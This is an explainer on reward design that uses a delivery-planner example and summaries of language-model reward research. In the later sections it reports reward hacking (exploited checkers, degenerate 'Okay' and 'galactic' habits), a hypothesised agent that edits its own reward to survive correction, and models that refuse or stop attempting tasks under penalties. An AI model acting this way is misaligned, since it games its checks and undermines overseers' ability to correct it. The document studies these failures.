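A split objective has only two parts, so the condition requires little more than that less driving is better at every noise level and less noise is better at every driving time. A sum also needs the *Thomsen condition*. Suppose the company finds a 30-minute route with some noise exactly as good as a silent 34-minute route, and a 30-minute route with a lot of noise exactly as good as a silent 40-minute route. Some noise is then worth 4 minutes and a lot of noise 10. A 34-minute route with a lot of noise must be as good as a 40-minute route with some noise, since both come to 44 minutes. If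 the company disagrees, no sum of a time score and a noise score will reproduce its ranking.

A third attribute doesn't always remove this problem. Gonzales gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails, because only two of the attributes are "solvable". An attribute is solvable, roughly, if people can adjust it finely enough to offset any change in the others. An attribute with only two values, such as day or night, isn't solvable.

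### Fast driving at night

Suppose the disturbance from one trip, in minutes, depends on the hour and the van's speed.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0 | 2 |
| Night | 1 | 10 |

Driving fast is worse than driving slowly at either hour, and driving at night is worse than driving by day at either speed, so preferential independence holds. But driving fast adds 2 minutes by day and 9 at night. The difference, 10 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 7, is the *interaction*, and no sum of a term for the hour and a term for the speed can reproduce it.

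Rescaling can remove the interaction if the company only wants to rank single trips. Replacing the 10 with a 3 keeps the four trips in the same order and makes each trip's cost a sum, with 1 added for night and 2 for fast.

Rescaling the costs to remove the interaction doesn't work for a planner that adds up costs over many trips. Suppose one plan has a fast trip at night and a slow one by day, for a true cost of 10, and another has a fast trip by day and a slow one at night, for a true cost of 3. The rescaled costs make both plans cost 3, so the planner ranks them equally. The only rescalings that always preserve the ranking of plans are multiplying every cost by the same positive number and, if all plans have the same number of steps, adding a constant, and neither can reduce an interaction of 7 to zero.

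Comparing gambles leads to the same conclusion. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence as indifference between certain pairs of gambles. Here, one gamble is a coin toss between fast at night and slow by day, and the other is between fast by day and slow at night. Both give a 50% chance of a night trip and a 50% chance of a fast one. The residents are not indifferent, since the first gamble's average cost to them is 5 minutes and the second's is 1.5. Fishburn proved that if people are indifferent between the gambles in every such pair, their utility is a sum. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, made this condition standard under the name *additive independence*. Fishburn also observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly.

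The mistake can make the planner choose the wrong speed. Suppose fast driving saves four minutes but causes disturbance equivalent to 2 minutes by day and 9 at night, so the van should drive fast by day and slowly at night. If the feedback covers all four kinds of trip equally, the best-fitting sum puts the disturbance from speed at 5.5 minutes, the average of 2 and 9. The planner then always drives slowly, which makes each daytime trip two minutes worse than a fast one, counting disturbance. If nearly all the feedback comes from daytime trips, the estimate is about 2 minutes, so the planner always drives fast and each night trip is five minutes worse than a slow one.

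The obvious remedy is to give the residual both inputs and a term for their product. With night and fast each equal to 0 or 1, the cost is

night + 2 × fast + 7 × night × fast

In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, Keeney (1971) derived general forms of this kind from *utility independence*. This condition requires only that people's preferences over gambles on one attribute don't depend on the level at which another is fixed. The plain sum is a special case of these forms.

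Modeling interactions between features requires more feedback. With ten yes-or-no features, a sum has 11 numbers to learn, terms for every pair add 45, and a complete table has 1,024 entries. Product terms can also give badly wrong results outside the range of the data. If a van moves so slowly that the formula codes its speed as −0.5, the effect of night becomes 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, and the planner treats night deliveries as a benefit to residents. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that this problem is general. If utility has no upper or lower limit, the forms the paper derives either reverse people's preferences over some attribute or reduce to the plain sum.

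### When the experts revise their part

An earlier section described an algorithm that counts driving time twice because it fits a separate reward to judgements of whole routes. Double counting can also develop later in a system that was correct when the company built it.

Suppose the planner has learned the correct residuals of 9, 2 and 0 for routes A, B and C. The experts then read the residents' complaints and add a noise charge of 9 minutes for A and 2 for B to the written cost. With the old residual still in place, the planner's totals become 48, 38 and 40. It still picks B, so nobody notices the error. But if traffic eases and C takes only 37 minutes, the planner switches to C, although B's true total of 36 is still the lowest.

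Subtracting the new charge from the residual would fix this. But if the experts had instead raised B's driving time by three minutes because of new traffic lights, subtracting the increase would be wrong, because it would cancel new information. For each revision, somebody has to record whether the experts learned something new or only wrote down what the residual already contained.

The company could instead keep the original comparisons and refit the residual after every revision. This avoids the bookkeeping if people judged whole routes, because the algorithm then fits the residual to the same answers using the new written cost. It takes storage and computing time, and comparisons made before the traffic lights were installed would no longer describe the routes correctly.

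### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose roadworks close B, and the company has these routes left.

| Route | Driving minutes | Households woken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 9 |
| E | 36 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 0 |

A weighted sum never chooses E, even though E looks like a sensible compromise and no other route beats it on both counts. E beats A only if each household counts for more than 1.2 minutes, and it beats C only if each counts for less than 1 minute, so no weight makes it beat both. This is usually described as a non-convex *Pareto frontier*, the frontier being the set of Pareto-optimal options.

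Missing E is a mistake only if the true objective isn't a weighted sum. If every household counts the same, either A or C is the best route. But suppose the harm is one-eighth of the square of the number of households. The total costs are then 40.1 for A, 38 for E and 40 for C, so E is best.

One alternative is to constrain the number of households woken. With a limit of five per morning, the planner chooses E, but with a limit of five on average, it can instead drive A on five days out of nine and C on the other four, which takes 34.4 minutes on average. Somebody has to choose the limit, and a hard limit has the same fault as the slack described earlier. The planner would reject a route that woke six households even if it saved a quarter of an hour.

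A less strict alternative is to transform each objective before adding them. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, recommend a curve that weights large losses much more heavily than gains of the same size. In a toy problem called BreakableBottles, their agent with a flexible trade-off solved the task faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold.

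The designer must also decide whether to apply the curve to each day's number or to the long-run average. Driving A on 40% of days and C on 60% takes an average of 36 minutes and wakes an average of 3.6 households. This mixture has a cost of about 40.1, worse than E, if the planner squares the number for each day, but about 37.6, better than E, if it squares the long-run average. Residents who are woken only on the days A is driven would presumably want the daily version. Smith and colleagues list whether to transform rewards or long-run values as an open question. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and very cautious curves might never act.

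A reader commenting on the post correctly notes that the result is still a single objective, only a more complicated one. But the reader also sees good reasons to keep the parts separate inside the system, since people can then inspect them and change how they combine while the system is running.

### Sums that work like "and"

A sum lets a very good score on one part make up for a bad score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied this for chatbots that should be both helpful and harmless. They call a response good on one property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Their combined reward is

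log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are rewards learned from comparisons, ref₁ and ref₂ are the rewards of the reference responses, and σ is the logistic function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on that property. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the total measures the chance that the response is good on both.

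In the paper's example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. The untransformed rewards add up to the same total for both responses, because each pair of odds multiplies to 81. But the chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second, so the transformed sum is clearly higher for the first.

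Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums while training a small language model. The transformed sum improved more responses on both properties at every strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. When they trained on one property at a time, the transformation also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which score well without helping much.

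This method assumes that judgements of the two properties are independent given the prompt and response, so it would miss a case like fast driving at night, where the harm lies in the combination. It also replaces the weight with two reference values. With a lower reference for helpfulness, the reward for helpfulness levels off sooner, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. When Wang and colleagues used a constant reference of zero, training on helpfulness alone gave worse results than with the ordinary reward. They point out that constrained training has a similar problem, because an earlier method had to query the true objective to find its thresholds.

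One advantage of this curve over a cap, for a planner, is that it flattens only at the top. It is nearly a straight line far below the reference, so a disastrous outcome still gets its full weight.

### Letting feedback tune the objective

In a *two-level scheme*, the planner optimises measurable quantities at the lower level, and people's feedback at the upper level adjusts how those quantities combine, rather than entering the planner's sum directly. David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed this for very general agents. The forum post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes their example, in which a user asks to get fitter. A neural network turns the user's heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network.

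The delivery company could start with a weight of zero on disturbance and raise it by 0.25 after each week that residents are unhappy. As shown earlier, the planner chooses B when the weight is between 4/7 and 3, so it would switch to B after the third bad week. Nobody would have to quantify the disturbance, and the company could add new signals or change the formula without making old feedback useless.

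But residents would have to put up with three bad weeks first. Slow feedback is also hard to interpret when several weights change at once. The planner still optimises the measured quantities between updates, so it can exploit them. In the post's example, an agent attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker.

The post's main objection concerns agents much more capable than a delivery planner. The post accepts that switching a system off and correcting its reward works well today, but expects a sufficiently good planner to foresee the correction and make plans that survive it. The planner could also take actions, such as editing its own reward, that would make a later update useless. The post offers no experiment to support this argument about how such agents would plan, but it is right that two-level schemes work only while people can observe bad results and still change the lower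 level.

### Written rules and learned rewards in language models

Language models are a good test case for ways of combining the two parts, because developers can check some qualities with a program but have to learn others from people. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes current practice as making a task verifiable whenever possible, for example by running tests on code, and using learned rewards for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness.

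An earlier system from OpenAI added the two. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They then wrote simple statements about responses, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. The total reward was

learned helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ × (estimate for statement i)

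They chose the weights wᵢ so that the *total* ranked sample responses in the order their safety policy required. This avoids double counting, because a rule gets little weight if the helpfulness reward already enforces it. Developers should therefore refit the weights whenever they change the helpfulness reward. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, a laptop could fit them in a few minutes.

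Human evaluators who did not know which model they were judging gave these results.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that drops when either number is low. The advantage over human comparisons is clear, but the 1.3-point advantage over training for helpfulness alone could be chance, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The evaluators were members of the research team.

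### Penalties written during training

Mu and colleagues had to know their rules in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method called Dynalize that writes rules while the model trains. The reward for response y to input x at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is a reward learned from human preferences, and h_j is 1 if the response shows the behaviour that penalty j describes and 0 otherwise. The researchers set λ to 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and a penalty is removed when no response triggers it any more.

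They tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing, training each model for 200 steps. Separate benchmarks, MindEval and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, measured quality.

| | Learned reward only | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, end of training | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Writing, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing, end of training | 54.8 | 60.5 |

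When training used the learned reward alone, that reward kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize finished with a lower learned reward and better quality. The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the counselling replies, which could have favoured Dynalize. With a different judge, however, the gap was slightly larger, with final scores of 3.54 for the learned reward alone and 4.06 for Dynalize.

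The habit of opening replies with "Okay" is another case where a sum doesn't fit the objective. Only the repetition is bad, so the harm depends on the whole collection of replies, but the training reward scores each reply separately. Penalising every "Okay" is a workable approximation, though it also punishes the occasional reply where the word is natural.

Baldo and colleagues also guard against double counting. A language model compares each proposed penalty with the existing ones and discards it if they already cover the same behaviour. They don't check for overlap between the penalties and the reward model, but this matters less because the proposer concentrates on behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

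The researchers also tried to repair the learned reward itself. They trained a new reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that targeted the discovered habits. Quality still rose and then fell, and the habits that appeared were mostly different from the earlier ones. The two reward models were about equally accurate on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so this measure did not reveal the problem. This suggests that designers should expect to correct a learned residual repeatedly while a system optimises it. Dynalize can make such corrections only after a bad habit has appeared in the model's responses, and checking every response adds work to training.

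### Penalties without a goal

Penalties can correct an objective but rarely replace one. A planner that minimised only disturbance would leave the van in the depot. Li and Shi (2026) report a similar failure in *RLVP*. When they penalised a 30-billion-parameter language model for errors in mathematical proofs and gave it no other reward, its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt the proof. Adding credit for progress fixed this in only one run out of three.

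The paper's own method rewards the outcome and penalises forbidden actions along the way. It is meant for agents that make phone calls or manage computers, tasks in which breaking a rule can make success more likely. The paper tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with a small model and five runs.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
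| Harmful actions per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is within the variation between runs. Harmful actions fell by more than 80%, and the model didn't achieve this by doing less. But because it failed most tasks with or without the penalties, the experiment can't show whether they would reduce the number of tasks a more capable model completes.

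Even a correct sum can be hard to learn from. Li and Shi's training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average reward. Suppose four attempts all fail and one of them breaks a rule with a penalty of 1. The average reward is −0.25, so the method discourages the rule-breaking attempt and reinforces the other three equally, even if one of them did nothing. Until some attempts succeed, the model learns only from the penalty. Li and Shi therefore add credit for following the rules and start with a few demonstrations of good behaviour.

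Many of their rules depend on history, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused, or reading a file before overwriting it. The state then has to include a record of past events, as with the residents' patience in the first section. The delivery planner would need such a record if the third van on a street in one morning were much worse than the first. But recording whether each of 20 streets has had zero, one, two or three vans multiplies the number of states by about a trillion, so a designer should record only the history that matters.

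Using a learned judge saves the work of writing fixed rules, but it worked badly in one customer service test, where the same model performed the task and judged it. The judge detected every violation but also wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable actions, and the model trained with it never completed a task. Training with a fixed rule instead led to less than half as many violations and an average success rate of 33%. However, the standard deviation was 47 points, which is consistent with one fully successful run and two complete failures, so the result is weaker evidence for the fixed rule than Li and Shi suggest.

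### Multiplying the parts

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two parts of the reward instead of adding them. The first part is 1 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that a person wrote the answer, as estimated by a discriminator, a separate model that learns to tell human answers from those of the model being trained.

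Suppose one bug fix fails its tests but has a 90% chance of looking human-written, and another passes but has a 10% chance. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0. If a designer adds the test score to twice the probability of looking human-written, the broken fix scores 1.8 and the working one scores 1.2. If the designer multiplies the two scores instead, the broken fix scores 0, whatever its style.

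On bug fixing, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping changes about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. In story writing, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. A third task had a deliberately faulty checker, which the model learned to exploit when trained on it alone. With the product, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little cheating, presumably because exploits don't look like human solutions.

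Damani and colleagues point out that a product needs no weight. But a product still fixes a trade-off. The average reward is the share of correct answers times the average human-likeness of those answers. A model that is right half the time with a human-likeness of 0.8 gets an average reward of 0.40, while one that is right 90% of the time with a human-likeness of 0.4 gets 0.36. A designer who cares mostly about correctness might not want that trade-off and has no weight to adjust. A product also gives every answer to a task zero when all of them are wrong, so the model learns nothing from its hardest tasks. Li and Shi mention another recent method, HERO, which still adds a checker's result to a learned score but adjusts the weighting according to how much the scores vary.

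Multiplying makes sense when one part is worthless without the other. A quiet route that delivers no parcels has no value, so the delivery company could sensibly multiply a route's score by 1 if the parcels arrived and by 0 if they didn't. But the company would accept a little more driving time for much less disturbance, or the reverse. For those two, a sum in minutes with an extra term for fast driving at night is easier to learn and to explain to residents.
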